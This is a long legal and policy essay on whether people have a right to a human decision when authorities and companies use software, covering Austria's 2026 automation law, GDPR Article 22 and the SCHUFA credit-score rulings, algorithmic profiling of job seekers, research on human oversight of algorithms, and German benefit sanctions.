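Until this year, an Austrian authority could not issue a formal decision without a person's approval. According to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the government's bill, the old law required an act of will by the authority in each case, which full automation could not provide. The bill (Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert wird*) removes this requirement for selected types of case by adding section 18a to the General Administrative Procedure Act.

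The responsible ministry specifies by regulation which types of decision may be automated. If the ministry has not, the individual authority may do so. Each type must be suitable for automation, given the facts and legal questions involved and the state of the technology. The authority has to keep a "determining influence" over the process. At a minimum, it must be able to trace how the system works, have documented a test phase, be able to intervene and carry out regular checks. According to Cornelißen's account of the explanatory notes, staff may do these checks by sampling. Every decision must carry a notice that no human made it.

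Austria treats discretion differently from Germany. Cornelißen reports that the Austrian notes do not regard discretion as an automatic obstacle to automation, for instance where the authority has laid down in advance how it will use it. This is a little odd, because officials are given discretion for the cases nobody could foresee, and an authority that fixes the answer beforehand has turned the discretion into a rule. Officials also do this with internal guidelines, but they can set a guideline aside when a case plainly does not fit.

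Under the bill's new section 57b, anyone who receives an automated decision has two weeks to object and, according to Cornelißen, need not give reasons. The objection voids the decision, and the authority may not automate its replacement. This comes closer to an enforceable right to a human decision than anything the German or French courts have ordered, but the right is statutory, and Cornelißen traces it to the EU's data protection rules, not to dignity. Objecting also has a drawback for people who got part of what they wanted. If the program grants a family 200 euros of the 300 it applied for, an objection appears to cancel the 200 until an official decides again.

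Automated penalties follow older procedures. The authority may send an anonymous fine, the usual penalty for minor traffic offences, without human approval. The recipient cannot appeal, but if nobody pays within four weeks, the fine lapses and the authority must investigate who was driving.

The Austrian Economic Chamber (WKÖ 2026) supported the bill as a way to speed up simple, standardised mass procedures. The digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) answered that the bill is not limited to such procedures and does not require a human to make the final decision. The group does accept automated decisions in low-risk mass procedures that follow clear rules, as it says in its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*.

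Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) set out the objections more fully in *KI in der Verwaltung*, written for the same group about an earlier draft. They object that the draft treats rule-based programs and trained models alike, lets ministries decide where to automate, and provides no independent supervision. They would keep machines out of cases that depend on weighing evidence or exercising discretion, and they give asylum as the clearest example. They also cite error rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal research tools. Those tools date from around 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but even a much lower rate would produce many wrong decisions across a million cases.

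Kneidinger and Lohninger base their constitutional argument on fair trial and equality. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, comes closer to a claim about human decisions as such. It says that final responsibility must lie with a human and that naming "the authority" is not enough. In parliament, the far-right FPÖ called the bill constitutionally questionable, while a Social Democrat replied that it left the constitutional framework untouched, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The Greens objected that an authority can withdraw an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, which leaves people unsure whether the decision will stand.

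The National Council, the lower house, passed the bill on 23 September 2026 with the votes of the governing parties. The upper house approved it on 8 October, despite a warning from the Greens that it would allow "digital arbitrariness" (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The new rules take effect at the end of the day on which the government publishes them in the law gazette.

### Being heard

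None of these courts found that a decision by machine in itself degrades a person. Some scholars believe it can. Mund (2020) gave the idea its German name in *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung*, "the right to a human decision", and Orwat (2024) approaches it from discrimination law in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*. Aziz Huq, an American constitutional lawyer, is the best-known sceptic. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examined the usual justifications, including accuracy, participation and individual treatment, and concluded that none supports a general right.

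The oldest justification for a right to a human decision is that people should be able to speak before the state acts against them. This is partly practical, since the person often knows something that isn't in the file. But people also care about being heard when it doesn't change the outcome, so a driver who loses after a judge has listened to his explanation has a different experience from one whose case was handled only through a form.

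The practical part of the argument for a human decision has weakened. In 2018 a claimant whose problem did not fit any box on the form was stuck, but a system built on a current language model can read her letter, ask a sensible question about it and change the result. If that counts as a hearing, the right to be heard does not require a human. Otherwise, a hearing must involve more than responding correctly to her words, perhaps a listener who understands what it is like to lose a month's rent. That view is respectable but demanding, because many officials decide quickly, on paper, and show no sign of such understanding.

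Huq's scepticism is persuasive on this point. Human officials make many decisions without any real participation by the person affected, and few people think the state violates someone's dignity by posting them a parking fine. A right to be heard by a person would either have to cover fewer decisions than its supporters suggest or rule out much ordinary administration that involves no computers.

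### Being treated as an exception

Rules work badly for unusual people, but a human official can notice when a case is not one the rule was meant to cover. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, uses the term "individual justice" for the ideal that each person should be judged on her own merits, without assuming that she will resemble others who look like her on paper. Orwat connects this ideal to dignity, arguing that sorting people by statistical group disregards their individual personalities.

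One reply is that officials generalise too. A customs officer who searches a traveller because she seems nervous relies on a belief about nervous travellers, which he may have formed from a handful of cases. A trained model can use hundreds of facts about the same traveller, so it may treat her more individually than the officer does.

A formula can use many facts about a person and still miss the one that matters. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts, very reliably, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. If the professor has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this will ignore the formula. Adding variables doesn't help unless one of them is about broken legs. Newer systems that read free text will catch many such facts, provided that someone puts them in the file.

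But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who may override a formula usually do worse than the formula alone, because they find too many exceptions like the broken leg. Allowing exceptions also lets the outcome depend on who decides. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A human decided all of these cases, yet it is hard to say that the applicants who drew the first judge received individual justice.

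This evidence weakens the claim that human discretion reliably serves individuals, but not the narrower claim that people should have some way to reach someone who can recognise that a rule has produced the wrong result in their case. Austria's objection procedure and the French administrative appeal both provide this after the automated decision.

### An official who can answer for the decision

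A third argument is that an official who refuses a permit can give her reasons, defend them in court and lose her job over the decision. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, add that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. Software does not meet this condition, however good its verdicts are, because it can never become the defendant, as a juror knows she could.

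Defenders of automated decisions usually reply that agencies are responsible for their software just as they are for their staff. A claimant sues the agency rather than the clerk. The reasons officials give may also be rationalizations made after the decision, whereas engineers can change one input to a program, rerun it and see how the result changes. This reply works well for rule-based systems, where the agency can defend the rule, but less well for trained models, because knowing which inputs changed a score does not show that the score justifies a refusal.

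The argument has some force, but it does not show that a human must decide each case. Someone must be able to defend the grounds of the decision, but that person may have examined them months earlier, when approving the rule. The French Council in effect requires this when it says that an authority must master its program.

### Officials who humiliate people and machines that get it right

Human officials can also degrade people, which counts against the claim that dignity requires a human decision. During Operation Bedcheck, early one Sunday in January 1963, social workers in Alameda County, California, went unannounced to the homes of mothers on welfare and searched their bedrooms and closets for men. A program that compared tax records would have been far less degrading, even if less accurate.

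The county dismissed Benny Parrish, one of its social workers, for refusing to take part. In 1967 the Supreme Court of California held that the searches were unconstitutional and that he had been entitled to refuse. The case supports both sides, because human officials carried out the humiliating searches but Parrish refused to. Developers can build limits into software, and some current models do refuse requests, but an agency that buys a program for a search is unlikely to pay for one that might refuse to carry it out.

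The sceptics' other main reply is that a model can be more accurate than a human decision-maker. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail cases in New York City and compared it with the judges. They estimated that the model could have cut crime by defendants on release by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. A defendant jailed because a judge misjudged him may reasonably doubt that a right to a human decision has helped him.

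Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a model is calibrated if the predicted outcome occurs for about 30% of the people it scores at 30%, and likewise for other scores. Calibration alone is a weak protection, because a model that gave everyone the average score would be calibrated. Huq asks for more, including safeguards against discrimination and error. Even so, the right he describes mostly concerns how a system treats people over many cases, so it gives less to someone who accepts that the system works well but says it was wrong about her.

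Once a German court has found that a measure violates dignity, the measure's accuracy cannot justify it. But accuracy can matter earlier, when the court is examining how the state has treated the person. If the court applies the test from the hijacking case, which is whether anything about the person can change the outcome, some programs pass. A program passes in that sense if it applies the right rule to the right facts and produces a different result when those facts change.

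### A tax bill and a prediction of neglect

Suppose a country taxes income above 12,000 euros at 25%. A nurse earns 40,000 euros, so a program calculates her tax as a quarter of 28,000, which is 7,000. The calculation leaves out a deductible 2,000 euros that she spent on a training course. She notices the mistake, sends the receipt and owes 6,500. No official needed to think about her as a person to reach the right amount. A human assessor who charged her 6,000 out of sympathy would have broken the law.

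In outline, section 155 of the German Fiscal Code lets a tax office assess tax by machine alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in a free-text field provided for this purpose on the return. She can therefore bring in a human before the decision by filling in that field.

Suppose that teachers and neighbours report 1,000 families to a child protection office, and that in 100 of them a child will suffer serious neglect. The office can investigate 150 families. Using their own judgement, its staff pick 50 of the families where a child will suffer serious neglect and 100 where nothing is wrong. A trained model picks 70 of the first group and 80 of the second. By using the model, the office would find 20 more children in danger and investigate 20 fewer families unnecessarily. On these figures, it would be hard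 to justify to the children a claim that dignity requires the less accurate method.

A mother on the model's list is still in a different position from the nurse. Her chance of being one of the 70 is 47%, so the model is more likely to be wrong about her. She cannot refute the prediction with a receipt, because it concerns what she might do in the future. If her score is high because she grew up in care and once claimed benefits, she cannot change those facts.

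How much this matters depends on what the office does next. If it sends someone to visit, the mother can show the visitor a full fridge and a cheerful child, and the score has only put her name on a list. If it took the child away because of the score, nothing she did that week could affect the outcome. That looks much more like the passengers' situation than a tax bill does. This is a fairly direct inference from the hijacking case, but no court has ruled on such a removal.

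Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores families reported to child welfare from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the county will later remove the child from the home. Staff then decide whether to investigate. Removal is an awkward target because it is the agency's own action, which is not quite the same thing as neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. It found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9%, and would have been 20% if staff had always followed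 the tool.

Those staff did what Meehl doubted people could do. They had information from the call that the tool lacked, and the power to act on it. Many reviewers lack one or both. The results are a good argument for human review in decisions like these, but they give no reason to pay officials to recalculate the nurse's tax.

German law already leaves the gravest of these decisions to a person. When a family court considers taking a child from its parents because of a danger to the child, the Act on Proceedings in Family Matters requires the judge to hear the parents in person. Their right to a human hearing comes from a procedural statute, so they do not need to prove that a machine would have violated their dignity.

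## Credit scores and the European rule on solely automated decisions

None of the courts discussed so far recognised a general right to a human decision, but EU legislation contains something close to one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. It binds both ministries and private companies, though the police follow separate rules. Article 22 is ordinary legislation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments wrote with three exceptions and can rewrite by majority vote. No German parliament can do this with the principle of dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law.

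### From a French data law to Article 22

The French act of 1978, which restricted decisions based on automatic personality profiles, bound private companies as well as the state. It also let people learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them. Its opening article prohibits computing from harming human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties, but does not mention dignity.

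The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, when it proposed a common data protection law. It explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence when a powerful institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow". In its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission added the concern that human decision-makers may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and abdicate their responsibility. Its example was an employer who rejects an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test.

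These arguments concern being heard and having someone answer for the decision. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, see a concern for human dignity behind them. That is a reasonable inference, but neither Article 22 nor recital 71, the passage of the preamble that explains the article, mentions dignity. The GDPR uses the word once, in a provision about employees' data.

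The first European version of the rule, Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive, covered only automated processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Article 22 omits that limit, but recital 71 still describes decisions that evaluate personal aspects, so lawyers still disagree about whether Article 22 covers a plain calculation like the nurse's tax bill.

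The exceptions to the rule are wide. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, and anyone may automate a decision with the person's explicit consent. In both cases the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Governments rely mainly on a third exception, which lets a state authorise automated decisions through a statute with suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore let software decide housing benefit claims by passing a law that protects the claimants, without having to show that no official could do the work.

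*Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020) treats Article 22 more as a design duty than as a ban, requiring whoever builds an automated decision system to assess its effects and reduce the harmful ones. This reading describes the article's exceptions well, but it offers little guidance on the harder problem of identifying who made the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it.

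### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, rates people's creditworthiness for banks, landlords and phone companies. It says it stores data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). To score a person, SCHUFA assigns her to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as its members did. In a simplified example, if 80 of 1,000 earlier borrowers with similar recorded characteristics failed to repay, SCHUFA would predict an 8% risk that she will fail to repay too, whatever she intends.

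The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this practice in *Case C‑634/21* on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

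Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA disputed the first condition, arguing that calculating a probability only prepares a decision that the bank makes later.

The judges disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, partly because under recital 71 a decision may include a "measure". Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. On the effects, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. They concluded that where a bank draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

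The CJEU's strongest reason for treating the score itself as a decision was that the woman might otherwise be unable to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not know how the score was calculated.

Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how its clients use the score. If one bank refuses everyone below 90 points and another reads the whole application first, the same calculation falls under Article 22 for the first bank and perhaps not for the second. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for constitutional lawyers, noted how much the result depended on the referring court's description of what banks do. Another company could still try to prove that its clients behave differently.

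Scholars had also disagreed about whether people must invoke Article 22 themselves. The CJEU called it a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had raised only one candidate, a German statute on scoring, and had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that point to the German judges but said such a statute must require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination, and must give people at least the right to human intervention, to state their view and to challenge the decision.

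Article 22 lists human intervention as a minimum safeguard only where a company relies on a contract or on consent. The court read the same safeguard into the exception for statutes, so any parliament that authorises automated decisions must provide for it too. Austria's two-week objection procedure fits this requirement. The court explained Article 22 as a protection against the particular risks of automated processing, above all discrimination and error, and did not mention dignity.

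### What the company has to explain

The next case also came from Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked why, the agency sent her information that made her credit look very good.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that a woman refused a phone contract was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision. The agency must explain in plain language which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For example, being told that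 she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years would be far more useful to her than a list of 250 weights.

Such an answer works less well for complicated models, where changing one input can alter the effect of the others. But she can learn from it whether a mistake in her file caused the outcome and whether she could do anything to change it.

The agency's other defence was trade secrecy. The court required it to give the disputed information to a judge or a supervisory authority, which would weigh the interests. The court restated that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights under the principle of proportionality. It cited the rights to data protection and private life in Articles 8 and 7 of the EU Charter, rather than human dignity in Article 1, which cannot be weighed against a trade secret.

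German civil courts were slow to follow. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) accused most of them of finding new arguments for their old position. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) did require an explanation of how much weight each input had, and accepted that opaque scoring can cause compensable harm if it leaves someone feeling powerless. Three months later the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München, 2025) saw no basis for a general order against automated scoring, which it thought the interests of lenders and credit agencies usually justified.

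On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside an order by the appeal court in Dresden. The order had required SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the most influential criteria in its credit scores (Pfitzer, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). Four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). One of the claimants had received a table of his scores from SCHUFA in 2023. His predicted probabilities of paying, calculated for the same bank, ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

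SCHUFA won the appeals, but the reasoning helps people whom a bank has turned down. A claimant must show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut this. Several appeal courts had required more proof. The argument that banking law obliges banks to assess credit themselves did not persuade the judges, because that duty is not evidence of how much weight bank staff give the score.

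According to Pfitzer, once the presumption applies, SCHUFA must do more than list data types marked from "++" to "–". It must explain how it arrived at those marks, how it weighs the data types against each other, and the reasons for any sharp differences between scores. It cannot refuse simply by calling this a trade secret. But the GDPR does not oblige it to show how scientifically reliable the score is.

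Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can look into the calculation only after it has hurt them. This is a real drawback for someone who plans to rent a flat next spring and would rather find a problem in the score now than after losing the flat. The wording of the GDPR did not force this outcome, since it requires information about the logic "at least" where there is an automated decision, which allows disclosure in other cases too. People can still ask for their stored data and correct errors in it before any decision is made. SCHUFA has also been replacing its old model since the spring with one based on twelve published criteria, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November.

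### Job seekers in Austria

The SCHUFA ruling concerned two private companies, but its logic also fits a public office where software scores people and an official decides. Austria's employment service had built such a system, which estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups: those with a high chance of finding work soon, those with a low chance in the longer run, and everyone in between. The service wanted to concentrate expensive training on the middle group.

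The model added up points and converted the total into a probability. In the version its developers published in 2018, being a woman lowered the total by 0.14, being 50 or older by 0.70, and having caring duties by 0.15, though this last deduction applied only to women. A man under 30 in the model's reference group had a total of 0.10, which gave him an estimated 52% chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months. A woman over 50 with caring duties and an otherwise identical record had a total of –0.89 and an estimated chance of 29%.

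The employment service replied that the model only described a labour market in which employers treat older women worse. That may be true, and a service could use such figures to give these women more help. In this system, though, facts a woman could not change could lower her estimate enough to move her away from training that might have improved her chances.

Advisers had the final say on each person's group. Austria's data protection authority nevertheless prohibited the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide start, partly because it feared that advisers would routinely adopt the result. A federal court lifted the prohibition that December. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set the lower court's decision aside (Ro 2021/04/0010). It held that calculating the score could already be an automated decision if the score largely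 determined what advisers did, even though they formally had the power to decide. It sent the case back for the lower court to determine whether the score had that effect.

This is a question of fact that is difficult to answer before a system is in use, but Poland provides some evidence of what happens afterwards. From 2014 its job centres also used a program to sort the unemployed into three groups, and clerks could change the result. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) reported that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. It is hard to believe that the rate was so low because a short computerised questionnaire was nearly always right.

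### Teachers in Italy

The Italian cases began with software that made the kind of solely automated decisions Article 22 describes. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used it to assign thousands of teachers to posts across the country. The software sent some teachers far from home and gave the posts they had wanted to lower-ranked colleagues, and the ministry could not give them an intelligible reason.

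A regional administrative court in Rome came close to imposing a constitutional ban. In a group of 2018 rulings, it held that software can assist officials but can never replace their judgement, however simple or accurate the procedure, and warned of an "Orwellian" abdication by the state. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, did not go that far. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, it described automation as useful for large numbers of standard cases. But it treated the algorithm like any other administrative rule, so the people affected must be able to understand it and judges must be able to review it in full.

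In ruling 8472 of December 2019, the Council drew on the GDPR to add two conditions. Software must not be the only basis of a decision, so someone in the process must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The authority must also prevent discriminatory effects. The teachers won again because nobody could work out how the program had treated them. Unlike the court in Rome, the Council was willing to accept algorithms even where an authority has discretion, so Italian law is more permissive on that point than Germany's section 35a.

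The teachers' complaint would have been just as strong if a clerk had drawn up the list. They needed to know the rule and have a way to show that the ministry had broken it. The requirement that a person be able to reject the result helps only if that person can see the error, and in this case even the ministry apparently could not.

### When the human only appears to decide

Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, considers all the relevant data and has some actual influence on results. Europe's data protection authorities set out these conditions in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Without these conditions, an agency could avoid the rule by hiring someone to approve every automated decision.

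The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023. The company had shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged suspected fraud. It said its staff had examined the cases, but it could not show what they had examined or how. The judges found that the human role was not much more than symbolic, and that Article 22 applied.

Even a conscientious reviewer may fail. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. Green concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them. They deferred to bad advice, overrode good advice and often could not tell one from the other. He also concluded that the promise of oversight let agencies adopt dubious systems and blame front-line staff when something went wrong.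 He proposed that an agency should have to show that oversight works before using it as a safeguard.

Later experiments support much of this, with some corrections. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people may defer to machines as such less than is often assumed, and that bad advice from a human can mislead an official just as easily.

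Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where the person was better than the system and worsen them where the system was better. Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than current ones. As models improve, a reviewer who changes their results will more often change correct ones, unless she has information the model lacks.

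Legislators expect human reviewers to catch discrimination as well as improve accuracy. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. This is not very surprising, because a lending officer who sees one refused application at a time cannot notice that the system refuses women more often than men with the same income. Detecting that pattern requires comparing hundreds of cases, which is an auditor's job.

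Individual review can be improved. Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and Matute (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, found that people resisted wrong advice better if they formed their own judgement before seeing it. Reviewers also do better when they have information that the tool lacks, as in Allegheny County. An agency that shows its officials only the score gives them neither advantage, and under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself may then count as the decision.

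### The AI Act and the plan to loosen Article 22

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI systems themselves. It classes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with many used in hiring. Under Article 14, providers must build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank or agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

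The EU AI Act's human oversight rules do not require a human to make each decision. An agency could satisfy Article 14 by having someone supervise a system that decides thousands of claims a day, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those claims. The Act's preamble connects human oversight with respect for dignity, and lists dignity among the rights at risk when software assesses benefits. A preamble can guide judges, but it does not create a right that a claimant could enforce.

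Article 86 of the Act may be more useful to her. It entitles people to an explanation of a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the bank or agency what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also applies when the system only supports the decision and an official signs it. Under the Act as passed, these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

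The Commission proposed changing Article 22 at the same time, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The new text would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but the one for contracts would apply even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a bank with trained loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs software to refuse a loan. Under the proposal, employing those officers would no longer weaken its argument. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve the change.

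## German benefit sanctions and the Dutch welfare fraud system

Article 22 governs how an authority or company reaches a decision, whether the decision affects a phone contract or someone's only income. German constitutional law also requires the state to secure a subsistence minimum, the material support a person needs to live in dignity. In November 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on this guarantee to strike down the harshest benefit cuts for jobseekers who broke the rules. Human caseworkers had ordered those cuts. Three months later a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using software to look for welfare fraud, but it based its ruling on privacy. Neither court had to decide whether a program may cut someone's income below the subsistence minimum.

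### How the court reviewed a benefit rate

Under the Hartz IV reforms of 2005, a single adult in need received 345 euros a month plus housing costs, and a child under 14 received 60% of that, or 207 euros. Several families sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) derived a right to a subsistence minimum from the dignity clause together with Article 20(1), which makes Germany a social state. The right covers physical existence and "a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life".

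The court distinguished this right from the absolute right to respect for dignity, which the object formula protects. Judges can enforce the absolute right without legislation, for example by forbidding the state to shoot down an airliner. But the concept of dignity does not specify an amount in euros, so the court left parliament some latitude over the sum and mainly examined how parliament had arrived at it. Parliament must assess all necessary spending realistically, in a transparent procedure, with "reliable figures and plausible methods of calculation".

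Parliament had not done this. It had started from statistics on what poor households spend, then made deductions for things like furs and gliders without checking whether any of those households had bought them. It had set the children's rate as a percentage of the adult rate without studying what children need, and so overlooked the cost of school materials. The court did not find 345 euros plainly too low, and it did not raise the payment. It ordered new rules by 31 December 2010. According to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*, the court accepted parliament's revised method in 2014 and said courts should step in only where the method was clearly defective. Under this approach, a stingy parliament may well pass if it calculates carefully, a weakness suggested by the title of Bittner's case note, *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency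 in an Ideal World*.

The 2010 judgment requires parliament to calculate transparently when it sets a benefit rate for everyone. It would help a lawyer challenge the rate if parliament let a trained model set it and could not retrace the result. But it does not entitle a claimant to an explanation when a benefit office uses opaque software to refuse her claim. She would have to seek that under data protection or administrative law.

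The judgment also allows parliament to cover typical needs with a fixed monthly amount, which a program can pay out as well as a clerk can. But parliament must provide extra money for a special need that recurs and that the person cannot avoid. A divorced father who spends 80 euros a month on train tickets to see his daughter may have such a need, but like the claimant with the repaid loan, he can report it on the form only if there is a field for it.

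### The 2019 ruling on sanctions

The sanctions case began with a man who turned down a job and later failed to take up a trial placement in another line of work. According to ESCR-Net's *Sanctions in Social Law, 1 BvL 7/16, Rn. (1-225)*, the job centre cut his benefit first by 30% (117.30 euros a month) and then by 60% (234.60 euros). The social court doubted that the law was constitutional and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

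DW's *German welfare sanctions are 'unconstitutional'* (2019) describes the three levels of cuts, each of which lasted three months. The court treated them differently.

| Cut | When the law required it | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the standard benefit | First breach of duty | Permissible in amount, but the office must be able to spare hardship cases and end the cut early |
| 60% of the standard benefit | Second breach within a year | Unconstitutional |
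| The whole benefit, including housing costs | Further breach within a year | Unconstitutional as the law stood |

The Federal Constitutional Court allowed the state to pay someone 30% less than the minimum that dignity requires, reasoning that the state may expect people to help end their own need and may back this up with sanctions. The state may not use sanctions to make people live more sensibly in general, and nobody loses the right to a subsistence minimum by behaving badly. Because the cuts take away money that people need to live on, the court applied proportionality strictly. As with the personality right, the link to the dignity clause did not rule out weighing the right against other interests.

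The government had little evidence that the larger cuts got people back to work. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) held that the longer a sanctions regime has been in force, the less it may rest on "mere assumptions". The judges also objected that officials had to impose a cut even where it caused extraordinary hardship, and had to keep it in place for three months even if the person started cooperating the next day. Until parliament passed new rules, officials could cut benefits by no more than 30%, and could waive the penalty in cases of extraordinary hardship.

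The judges left one exception. The state might be allowed to stop the whole benefit if someone refuses, for no good reason, a suitable job that is actually available and would pay enough to live on. Like the hijackers in the 2006 case, that person controls the outcome, though the court did not compare the two cases. Someone who can no longer do anything about the breach and must wait out the three months has no such control.

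The 2019 ruling gives little support to the idea that dignity requires a human decision. Human officials handled every one of these sanctions, but their involvement did not cure the defect, because the statute left them no more room to consider hardship than it would have left a program.

### Which parts of a sanction software could handle

A program could do much of the routine work in a sanction case. It could check whether the office sent the invitation in time, count earlier breaches, calculate 30% of the standard benefit and ensure that combined cuts never exceed the limit. It could also restore the full payment as soon as the claimant cooperates, perhaps more reliably than a caseworker would.

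Hardship is harder to automate because the court required the office to consider all the circumstances of the individual case. Parliament could list some situations in advance, such as pregnancy or an eviction notice, for a program to check, but a closed list would again miss people whose circumstances nobody had anticipated. The relevant facts are also often missing from the file. An office that wants to automate sanctions therefore needs a way for claimants to raise anything they consider important, and someone or something able to act on it.

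A current language model can follow up on a claimant's letter, so the follow-up need not come from a person. The court did not consider this possibility, and it called for attention to the individual case without specifying who must give it. Ordinary law does not settle the matter either. Under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, a benefit office may issue a decision entirely by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Unlike the general rule in section 35a, this provision does not exclude decisions that involve discretion. Judging from the wording, a letter about hardship would presumably be reason to involve an official.

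The cautious solution would be to let software cancel or shorten a benefit cut on its own, but require an official to confirm every cut that goes ahead. A wrongful cut may leave someone unable to buy food, while wrongly sparing someone loses the state only a modest sum. The official would still need to examine the case properly. An official who sees only "did not attend, no certificate, recommend 30%" and approves it adds no more than the Polish clerks who almost never changed the computer's result.

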